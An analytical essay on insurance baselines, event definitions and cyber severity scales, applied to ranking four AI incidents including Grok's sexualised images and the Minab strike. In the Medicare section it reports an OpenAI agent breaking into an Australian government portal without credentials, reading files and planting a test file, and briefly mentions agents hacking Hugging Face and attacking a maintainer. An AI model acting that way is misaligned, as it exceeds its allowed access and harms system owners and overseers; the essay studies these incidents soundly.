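The usual calculation takes the firm's results from the previous year and adjusts them for anything else that would have changed them, as the judges explain in the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority (Appellant) v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a test case on pandemic losses. The insurer works out the firm's gross profit as a share of its turnover and applies that rate to the turnover it has lost:

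payment = rate of gross profit × (expected turnover − actual turnover) + extra costs of keeping the business running.

Gross profit in this sense includes fixed costs such as rent, which a firm still has to pay while it is closed.

Last year's turnover is a historical baseline, and it may differ from what this year's would have been. Most policies therefore have a *trends clause*, which turns it into a counterfactual baseline. If sales were growing by 10% a year, the insurer adds 10% to last year's figure. If a planned strike would have closed the factory for a week anyway, the insurer subtracts a week's turnover. The adjustment can favour either side. The UK Supreme Court quotes a 1927 textbook that calls the scheme "a comparison of the abnormal with the normal". After a disaster that hits a whole city, the insurer and the firm can disagree about whether "normal" describes only the firm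 or the city as well.

### An undamaged hotel in a ruined city

Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck New Orleans in autumn 2005. The authorities ordered everyone to leave, and a curfew lasted from 27 August until the end of September, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Orient-Express Hotels Ltd v Assicurazionie Generali SA* (2010). The storms damaged the Windsor Court Hotel, which stayed closed throughout September and October. Its owner, Orient-Express Hotels, claimed the lost income from its insurer, Generali, under a policy governed by English law.

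The policy covered losses "directly arising from Damage", which it defined as physical damage to the hotel. Its trends clause measured those losses against what the hotel would have earned "but for the Damage". Three arbitrators took these words literally and imagined an intact hotel in a ruined city. That hotel would have had no guests during the weeks when nobody could visit New Orleans, so the main part of the policy paid nothing for those weeks. *The Good, the Bad & the Ugly*, a commentary by Fenchurch Law, a firm that acts for policyholders, adds that the owner got a limited award under two policy extensions, for loss of access and for the area's loss of attraction.

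The owner appealed to the High Court, where Mr Justice Hamblen could consider only errors of law. He dismissed the appeal in May 2010, though he thought there was "considerable force" in much of the owner's argument. He gave permission for a further appeal, but the two sides settled before the Court of Appeal heard it.

The wording supports the arbitrators' reading, since the clause removes the damage to the hotel and does not mention removing the storm that caused it. An insurer could add that it had set its premium for the risk to one building, and that a hotel worried about the rest of the city could buy extensions, as this one had. The main objection, reported by Fenchurch Law, is that the policy pays less the more widespread a disaster is. The hotel would have been paid in full after a fire confined to its building, but it received very little after a hurricane that also wrecked the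 surrounding area.

The reading also leaves part of the loss without a cause. While the hotel was closed and the city was empty, neither repairing the hotel nor reopening the city would alone have brought guests back. By a "but for" test, then, neither kind of damage caused the loss, although together they plainly did. The asbestos mines presented the same difficulty, since each owner could blame the others.

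### Why the Supreme Court overruled it

The COVID-19 pandemic raised the problem on a national scale. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, agreed with eight insurers to bring a test case on behalf of policyholders, and the courts considered 21 sample policy wordings. Some covered losses from a notifiable disease within a set distance of the premises, typically 25 miles. Others covered losses when the authorities prevented access to the premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions even if nobody within 25 miles had fallen ill, and that a restaurant would still have lost most of its customers if it had been allowed to stay open.

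If the first argument had succeeded, hardly anyone could have claimed under the disease clauses, because the national lockdown would have happened even without the cases around any one business. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in January 2021. It held that each case of COVID-19 known to have occurred by the date of a government measure was an equally effective cause of that measure, so a business needed only one case within its radius. Lord Briggs, who agreed with the result, observed that there were close to a million joint causes or more, whereas earlier insurance disputes typically had two or three.

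For the other policies, the court relied on an established rule of insurance law. When an insured cause and an uninsured cause together produce a loss, the insurer pays unless the policy expressly excludes the uninsured one. The trends clause could not remove that cover, because it is a method for calculating the size of a loss, not a test of which losses are covered. The court therefore allowed adjustments only for circumstances unconnected with the insured event and its underlying cause. An insurer can still subtract the effect of an unrelated strike, but not the effect of the pandemic.

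This holds even for losses that began before the cover did. The court gives the example of a pub where fear of infection had cut turnover to 70% of the previous year's by the week before the government closed it. Suppose the pub normally took £10,000 a week, had a gross profit rate of 60% and stayed closed for ten weeks. The lower court would have started from £7,000 a week and awarded £42,000, while the Supreme Court would start from £10,000 and award £60,000.

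The judges also looked at how insurers had handled earlier claims. In November 2009 a river flooded all the shops on the main street of Cockermouth, in northern England, and the street was a building site for the next six months. A single undamaged shop would have had few customers, but insurers paid each shop as if the flood had damaged only its own premises. In a textbook example from 1990, a storm damages a hotel and the only bridge to it. If the hotel takes two months to repair and the bridge six, the insurer pays for only the hotel's two months, at the turnover it would have had with the bridge intact.

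An American case shows that the arbitrators' baseline does not always favour insurers. Hurricane Katrina also damaged the Imperial Palace casino in Mississippi. When it reopened, it earned far more than before, because many nearby casinos were still closed. The owner wanted its loss calculated as if the storm had closed its competitors but left its own casino undamaged, which would have based the payment on those higher profits. A US appeals court refused, and based the loss on what the casino would have earned if there had been no hurricane.

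Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt wrote the main judgment in the pandemic case. Both had ruled against the hotel owner in the earlier case, Leggatt as one of the arbitrators and Hamblen as the judge who dismissed the owner's appeal in 2010. They now concluded that the earlier decision was wrong.

Under the new rule, the insured event must still be an effective cause of the loss, so a travel agency that had to close its shop could not claim for walk-in customers it lost solely because of travel restrictions. Cover is also limited to the interrupted part of a business. Suppose that a clothes retailer usually sells £40,000 a month in its shop and £60,000 online, and that during a lockdown the shop sells nothing and online sales fall to £45,000. The calculation includes the £40,000 lost in the shop but not the £15,000 lost online, although the pandemic caused both. Lord Briggs also stressed that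 the court was interpreting a contract, not deciding what a wrongdoer owes to a victim.

### One claim under both rules

Suppose a hotel had a turnover of $1 million in each of September and October last year, with a gross profit rate of 60%. A new competitor has since cut its turnover by 10%, so its turnover would normally be $900,000 a month. A hurricane then closes the hotel for September and October this year. If the storm had damaged the city but not the hotel, the hotel would have earned nothing in September and $300,000 in October.

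| | Expected turnover, 2010 rule | Payment | Expected turnover, 2021 rule | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | $0 | $0 | $900,000 | $540,000 |
| October | $300,000 | $180,000 | $900,000 | $540,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $180,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,080,000 |

Under the 2021 rule, the insurer pays six times as much for the same closed hotel. Both rules subtract the effect of the new competitor, because it had nothing to do with the storm.

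Suppose that by October the city is full of repair crews and most other hotels are still closed, so an undamaged hotel would have taken in $1.5 million that month. Under the 2010 rule, the insurer pays $900,000 for October. Under the 2021 rule, it still pays $540,000, because only the 2010 baseline changes with conditions in the rest of the city.

AI companies that compare a new model with rivals' models are also using a baseline that may already include damage. But the court's solution is hard to apply here. One storm damaged both the hotel and the city, so it was clear what to remove from the comparison. Rival AI models come from separate companies, so removing them all would require an argument that they share an underlying cause, such as a race between developers.

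### How long a loss lasts, and where one event ends

Policies also limit the time over which a loss counts. A *waiting period* excludes the first hours or days of an interruption, and an *indemnity period* sets the date after which the insurer stops paying. Suppose a firm loses £10,000 of gross profit a day for 100 days, and its policy has a waiting period of three days and an indemnity period of 90 days from the event. The insurer pays for days 4 to 90, or £870,000 of the £1 million lost. If the firm instead had fifty separate two-day interruptions, it would also lose £1 million but would receive nothing, because none of them would outlast the waiting period.

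Insurers buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance, which usually pays when the claims from a single event exceed a fixed amount. The contract therefore has to define an event. Lord Briggs remarked that people can properly call a storm or a flood one "occurrence" even if it lasts a long time and moves across the country. Reinsurance contracts are stricter, with an *hours clause* that groups losses from one cause within a set number of consecutive hours, commonly 72 for a storm and 168 for a flood. The insurer can usually choose when the period starts, as long as no two periods overlap.

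In an invented example, a storm leads to claims of £10 million, £20 million, £50 million, £50 million, £20 million and £10 million on six successive days, and the reinsurer pays whatever exceeds £50 million per event.

| How the days are grouped | Claims per event | Reinsurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| One event of six days | £160 million | £110 million |
| Days 1–3 and days 4–6 | £80 million, £80 million | £30 million + £30 million = £60 million |
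| Day 1, days 2–4 and days 5–6 | £10 million, £120 million, £30 million | £70 million |

The damage is £160 million in every row. Under a 72-hour clause, the insurer would choose the last grouping, which brings in £10 million more than splitting the storm in half.

This kind of rule suits sudden events. All 40 deaths in the invented case A would fall within one 72-hour period. Case C has 5 extra deaths a month, an average of half a death every 72 hours, so it would not count as a large event whenever the period started.

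The insurance industry also has thresholds for calling something a catastrophe. Many contracts use the designations of Property Claim Services, a unit of the US data company Verisk. In 1997, Property Claim Services raised its threshold from $5 million to $25 million of insured property losses. The event must also affect a significant number of policyholders and insurers. Because the threshold counts only insured losses, a flood that destroyed $200 million worth of uninsured homes might not qualify.

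### A five-level scale for cyberattacks

Until recently cyberattacks had no equivalent. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit organisation, began rating them in February 2025 on a scale from 1 (least severe) to 5. According to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*, the insurer CFC and the law firm Weightmans launched the Centre, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre, chairs its technical committee. The Centre considers events that could cost more than £100 million, affect several organisations and leave enough data for an assessment.

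The Centre uses a grid with two measures. The affected population is the number of organisations that lose £1,000 or more in their UK operations, and the financial impact is the total loss to that population (quoted in IT Brew, 2025). Category 1 starts at £100 million and Category 5 covers losses above £5 billion, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*. The Centre also aims to give the insurance market a common definition of a "systemic" cyber event. If contracts adopt that definition, a rating could help decide who pays, so it matters that the Centre publishes its reasoning.

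The Centre's first rating covered the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op in April 2025. CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* reports an estimated cost of £270 million to £440 million for the two retailers and associated parties. The Centre gave the two attacks a single rating, in part because one attacker claimed responsibility for both. Grouping attacks can determine whether they get a rating. For example, two linked attacks that cost £80 million each would exceed the threshold only if grouped.

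The second rating, Category 3, went to the attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in late August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) estimated the loss at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and the number of affected UK organisations at more than 5,000. Category 3 requires a loss of £1 billion to £5 billion and a material impact on more than 2,700 organisations. The attack had a single main victim, and the other organisations were affected because they supplied Jaguar Land Rover or sold its cars, not because the attack spread to their computers.

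Most of the estimate is a business-interruption calculation. Jaguar Land Rover's UK factories normally made nearly 5,000 cars a week, and the Centre assumed that the company lost £108 million in fixed costs and profit for each week the factories were idle.

1. The factories stopped for about five weeks, at a cost of 5 × £108 million = £540 million.
2. From 8 October production recovered in a straight line until early January 2026, or for about 13 weeks. If it restarted from close to zero, the average loss over that time was half the full rate, so the cost was 13 × £54 million, or about £700 million.
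3. For three months after that, the factories were assumed to run at 120% of their earlier output, which makes up for some of the loss.

The second step is a rough reconstruction, but it suggests that the slow recovery cost the carmaker more than the shutdown did. Each extra week before full production would add about £54 million. The Centre made its estimate using information available on 17 October, so it had to guess how long the recovery would take. Losses at suppliers and dealers, and the cost of rebuilding the computer systems, make up the rest of the £1.9 billion.

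Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* (2026) reports that four to six people, led by two actuaries, worked on the estimate full time for over a month, using public data and conversations with suppliers. Five experts then tested the result in a half-day workshop. Jaguar Land Rover did not comment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* praised the Centre's reports as transparent and impartial, and recommended them to policymakers elsewhere. The Centre plans to start rating events in the United States in 2027. Martin told Computer Weekly in 2026 that a disruptive attack by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has gained access to infrastructure networks, would be a Category 5.

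### What a national, financial scale leaves out

The attack halted Jaguar Land Rover's factories around the world, but the £1.9 billion figure excludes its overseas operations and its foreign suppliers and dealers. Excluding them makes sense for a scale of harm to the UK economy, but it limits comparisons between events. If a faulty update to an AI coding tool cost British firms £90 million and firms elsewhere £9 billion, the Centre would not rate it.

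The affected population also consists of organisations, not people. Suppose fraudsters used cloned voices to take £2,000 each from 100,000 British pensioners. The total of £200 million would be above the threshold, but none of the victims would be an organisation. The grid also leaves out effects on employees, although the Cyber Monitoring Centre reports that some of the carmaker's suppliers cut pay or laid off staff, and calls the human impact significant.

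The Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale counts injuries and deaths only through their cost to organisations, although the Centre notes that earlier cyber incidents in healthcare endangered lives. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre includes loss of life in its definition of a national emergency, along with severe economic or social consequences. The two scales are numbered in opposite directions, so a "Category 1" cyberattack can be either a national emergency or the mildest event on the Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale.

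The scale probably overstates some losses to the country as a whole, because its definition of financial impact adds up what the affected organisations lost and does not mention what their competitors gained. If a shopper who could not order from Marks & Spencer bought the same shirt from another British shop, that shop gained the sale that Marks & Spencer lost.

### Insuring harm from AI

Business-interruption cover protects a firm's own income. Harm that a firm's AI system does to other people falls under liability insurance. Many liability policies written before the current generation of AI don't mention the technology, so firms may be able to claim for such harm. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities linked to AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to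 use its exclusions.

The exclusions differ in how strong a link to AI they require. Berkley drafted one for directors' and professional liability that applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI, by anyone. Verisk, which writes standard wordings for US insurers, made three optional exclusions available for general liability policies from January 2026. These apply only to generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images or code. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a firm's products and completed work.

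None of these exclusions uses a baseline, because they depend on whether a claim arose from AI rather than on how much harm AI added. Suppose an engineer uses a chatbot to write safety instructions and fails to check them, and an injured customer claims $1 million. If engineers working without a chatbot make the same mistake half as often, AI accounts for half of the expected harm on a counterfactual baseline, but a broad exclusion could remove coverage for the whole $1 million.

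Under the English rule on joint causes applied in the pandemic case, an insurer pays for a loss with an insured and an uninsured cause unless the policy excludes the uninsured one. An AI exclusion can therefore reduce the payment for a loss caused jointly by human and AI error from the full amount to nothing. Insurers filed these wordings in the United States, where courts have their own rules on joint causes, which vary by state.

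Some insurers instead sell policies specifically for AI. In May 2025 the Financial Times described cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London, developed with the start-up Armilla, for legal claims over errors by chatbots and other AI tools. The insurers pay only if the system performs worse than it did at the outset, for example by giving correct answers 85% of the time after starting at 95%. Since 2018 the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover against an AI system's failure to reach an agreed level of performance.

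The baseline in the Lloyd's policy is the system's own earlier record. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% raises its monthly errors from 500 to 1,500. A competing chatbot that was 85% accurate from the start would make as many errors without triggering the policy. This baseline is reasonable for an insurer, which can test a system before setting a premium and then insure against decline, but it makes the policy a poor guide to which chatbot does more harm.

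Insurers worry most about many claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's error that led to thousands of losses at once. Whether such an error counts as one event could matter as much as its size. Suppose that a faulty model update leads to 10,000 claims of $50,000 each, totaling $500 million, and that a reinsurer pays whatever exceeds $10 million per event. The reinsurer pays $490 million if the update counts as one event, and nothing if each claim counts as a separate event.

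## Four AI incidents ranked under each set of rules

Seven of the sets of rules described so far give very different rankings of four events: sexualised images that people made with the chatbot Grok, harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm, an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government data portal, and a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The breach comes last or joint last in all seven. The strike, which killed at least 150 people, comes first under some sets of rules, but others exclude it.

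### The Grok images

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) covers 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, collected without filtering for content. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, most of them women. About 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18, including some children under five. In the same week, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329* describes the usual pattern, in which a user asked Grok to alter someone's photograph and Grok posted the result publicly in the thread.

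The two main estimates of the total are inconsistent. The OECD reports a figure of 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January, an average of more than 10,000 an hour, but Gomez and colleagues put the peak at 6,700 an hour. The two counts are probably based on different definitions or samples. At 6,700 an hour for all 12 days, the total would be about 1.9 million, which would not change the ratings below.

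### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

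OpenAI told the agency that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government also confirmed the agent accessed non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

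OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia about it until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab. A United Nations mission put the deaths at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from at least 150 to 180. About 120 of the dead were children.

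In this campaign, US forces chose targets with the help of Maven, a Palantir system that reportedly included Anthropic's model Claude. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Its sources, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, also blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg report, but its headline mentions only the last of these causes.

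The Guardian article *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* puts less weight on AI than on a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the school as a military facility. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

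These accounts are compatible, because a targeting system can pass on an error from an old database and a human can then approve it. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

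### The results

The remaining case is the harmful conversations about suicide and self-harm, of which US users had an estimated 4 million in 2025.

Few official ratings exist. The OECD's monitor lists the severity of both the Grok images and the Minab strike as "AI incident". Gomez and colleagues, independent researchers, scored the Grok images and a broader case of psychological harm from chatbots at level 3 on the MIT scale. The other results in the table come from applying each framework's published wording to the facts above, and no authority has endorsed them. The MIT row uses the level descriptions from the survey of 272 experts. A question mark means the result depends on a disputed fact or a close judgement.

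| Rules | Grok images | Chatbot conversations | Medicare breach | Minab strike | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Serious incident | Serious incident (?) | Incident | Serious incident or disaster (?) | Minab first or tied, Medicare last |
| MIT scale, 1 to 5 | 3 or 4 (?) | 3 (?) | 1 or 2 | 4 (?) | Minab first or tied, Medicare last |
| California's SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable (?) | Not reportable (?) | None |
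| EU definition | Serious incident (?) | Serious incident if linked to a death (?) | Below the threshold (?) | Outside the law's scope | Grok and chatbots tied, the others unranked |
| OpenAI's severe harm | Below the threshold | Unknown | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | None, unless chatbots reach the threshold |
| EM-DAT entry rules | Not included | Not included | Not included | Enough deaths, but an act of war (?) | Minab first, or none |
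| Cyber Monitoring Centre | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | None |

The Medicare breach counts as an OECD incident because the monitor treats unauthorised access as harm to property, as it did in its entry on a similar break-in, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (OECD, 2026). On the MIT scale, the breach is level 1 if the rater counts only damage to the server. It is probably level 2 if the rater includes the government's response, since a taskforce and a review by several agencies must have cost more than $10,000.

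The bottom rank is the only one that stays the same in every row. The Medicare breach is always last or joint last, mainly because nobody is known to have been hurt. Minab ranks first whenever the rules count deaths and include acts of war, but only if AI contributed to the strike. No row clearly separates the Grok images from the chatbot conversations, so a rater who wants to rank one above the other also has to decide something else, such as whether to count victims or deaths.

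### Exclusions and proof of cause

Minab drops from first place to unranked because of the kinds of events the rules cover, not the amount of harm. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses. EM-DAT catalogues natural and technological disasters, so it would probably leave out a missile strike in a war, although the strike killed far more people than EM-DAT's threshold of ten.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk probably does not cover the Minab strike. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, though that exclusion may not apply, because the UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. But the definition also covers only certain kinds of incident, and a strike on a target that a human approved is probably not one of them.

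The Medicare breach has the opposite problem under SB 53, because an agent broke into a server apparently without human oversight, but the harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion. The known facts don't show that the agent deceived OpenAI, so the law's deception category probably doesn't apply either. If the breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell California by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

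The framework that Gomez and colleagues tested could reverse the order of these two events. Its military exclusion would probably remove Minab, while the agent that broke into a government server without its developer noticing for weeks might trigger immediate escalation as a loss of control. This is uncertain because Gomez and colleagues assigned only an alert to the incident in which a coding agent attacked a software maintainer.

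Proof of cause matters most for Minab and the chatbot conversations. Nobody disputes that Grok made the images or that OpenAI's agent broke into the portal, but neither event is known to have killed anyone. The OECD and EU ratings for the chatbots depend on whether particular deaths can be linked to particular conversations.

The OECD's definition allows an indirect link, so Minab can qualify even if AI was only one cause among several. The reporting form by Perset and colleagues has options for both "overreliance" and "human error", which fit the press accounts well. The monitor's entries on the strike give different causes. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated 13 March, gives Maven a central role in choosing targets. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated five days later, blames a fatal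 error by a military AI system, "reportedly Claude". The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), from June, acknowledges uncertainty about how the military used Claude.

If the Pentagon found that AI had played no part, Minab would no longer count as an AI incident. The Grok images and the chatbot conversations would then share first place under the OECD's definitions.

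### Subtracting a baseline

None of the seven ratings subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. Doing so could lower Minab's rank. Suppose there was a 50% chance that US forces, using the same outdated database but no AI, would have hit the school anyway. With the UN mission's count of 157 deaths, the expected excess would be 157 × 0.5, or about 79 deaths. Minab would then drop from level 4 to level 3 on the MIT scale and tie with the chatbot conversations. Any chance above about 36% would have the same effect.

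The true chance that human analysts would have made the same mistake is unknown. The outdated database suggests that they could have. But according to Erfan, the military relied on AI for work that used to take analysts hours, and in that time someone might have noticed that the building was a school.

The Grok images would remain a large harm even if we subtracted those that users would have made with other tools. If that were nine tenths of them, about 300,000 would still be attributable to Grok, including about 2,300 that probably showed minors. How much harm chatbots add beyond the baseline is unknown.

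The Medicare breach might even have had a net benefit. The agent exploited a flaw that could be used without a password, and the agency began to fix it after OpenAI's email. If criminals would otherwise have found the flaw before the agency did, the breach may have prevented more harm than it caused. But the flaw stayed open for the 83 days before OpenAI told the agency, and criminals could have exploited it during that time.

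### One event or a cluster

The Grok images and most of the chatbot conversations would probably rate no higher than level 3 on the MIT scale if each were rated separately. Both cases rank near the top because of a choice to count many small events as one. SB 53 requires a single incident, so their combined size doesn't count under that law.

The Medicare breach might also rank higher if a rater clustered it with the Hugging Face break-in as one continuing failure to control agents. That cluster would include several organisations in at least two countries, but the Cyber Monitoring Centre would still not rate it without losses of at least £100 million in the UK.

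Minab has the opposite problem, because the OECD monitor split one strike into at least three entries. Their death counts are around 120 children, 165 to 180 civilians and more than 175 civilians. Adding these counts would give at least 460 deaths, about three times the UN mission's figure. The AI Incident Database covers the strike in a single entry, *Incident 1492*.

### Deaths or people affected

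Far more people died in Minab than in any single chatbot case, and the other two events have no recorded deaths. Ranked by people affected, Minab is probably third. Hundreds of people there were killed or injured or lost a child, but the Grok images and the chatbot conversations involved far more people.

On the MIT scale, a violation of rights reaches level 4 when it affects hundreds of thousands of people, but nobody has counted the victims in the 3 million Grok images. An average of 15 images per victim would mean 200,000 victims and level 4, while an average of 100 would mean 30,000 victims, which fits level 3 better. AI Forensics found more than 350 public figures in about 1,200 of the images it sampled, or roughly three images each. This is only weak evidence for level 4, because a sample misses most of the images of any one person.

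Under OpenAI's threshold, which combines deaths with grave injuries, the chatbots have the best chance of ranking first. If 1 in 2,000 of the 4 million harmful conversations led to a death or grave injury, the total would be 2,000, enough to count as "thousands". There is no evidence that the share is this high, and little evidence that it is lower. The 157 deaths at Minab fall far short of the threshold, whatever a rater decides about their cause.

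Gomez and colleagues also suggest adjusting severity for the vulnerability of the people affected, which existing scales don't do. An image of a child would then rate higher than the same image of an adult, and a harmful reply would rate higher if the recipient had psychosis. The adjustment would raise the severity of every event except the Medicare breach, which would widen the gap at the bottom of the ranking but wouldn't settle the order at the top.

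### Days or years

The deaths at Minab happened in one morning, so counting over a longer period hardly changes the total. The harmful chatbot conversations continue all year, at an average of about 11,000 a day. That would be about 130,000 in the 12 days in which Grok made 3 million images. If the images had stopped on 9 January, the conversations would have outnumbered them after about nine months. According to the OECD, the images did not stop completely. An image and a conversation are also not equally harmful, so this comparison shows only how the counts depend on the period measured.

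The same is true of deaths. If chatbots caused 5 extra deaths a month, as in the invented case C, the total would pass Minab's 157 in the 32nd month. A rater who stopped counting after a year would find 60 deaths and still rank Minab first.
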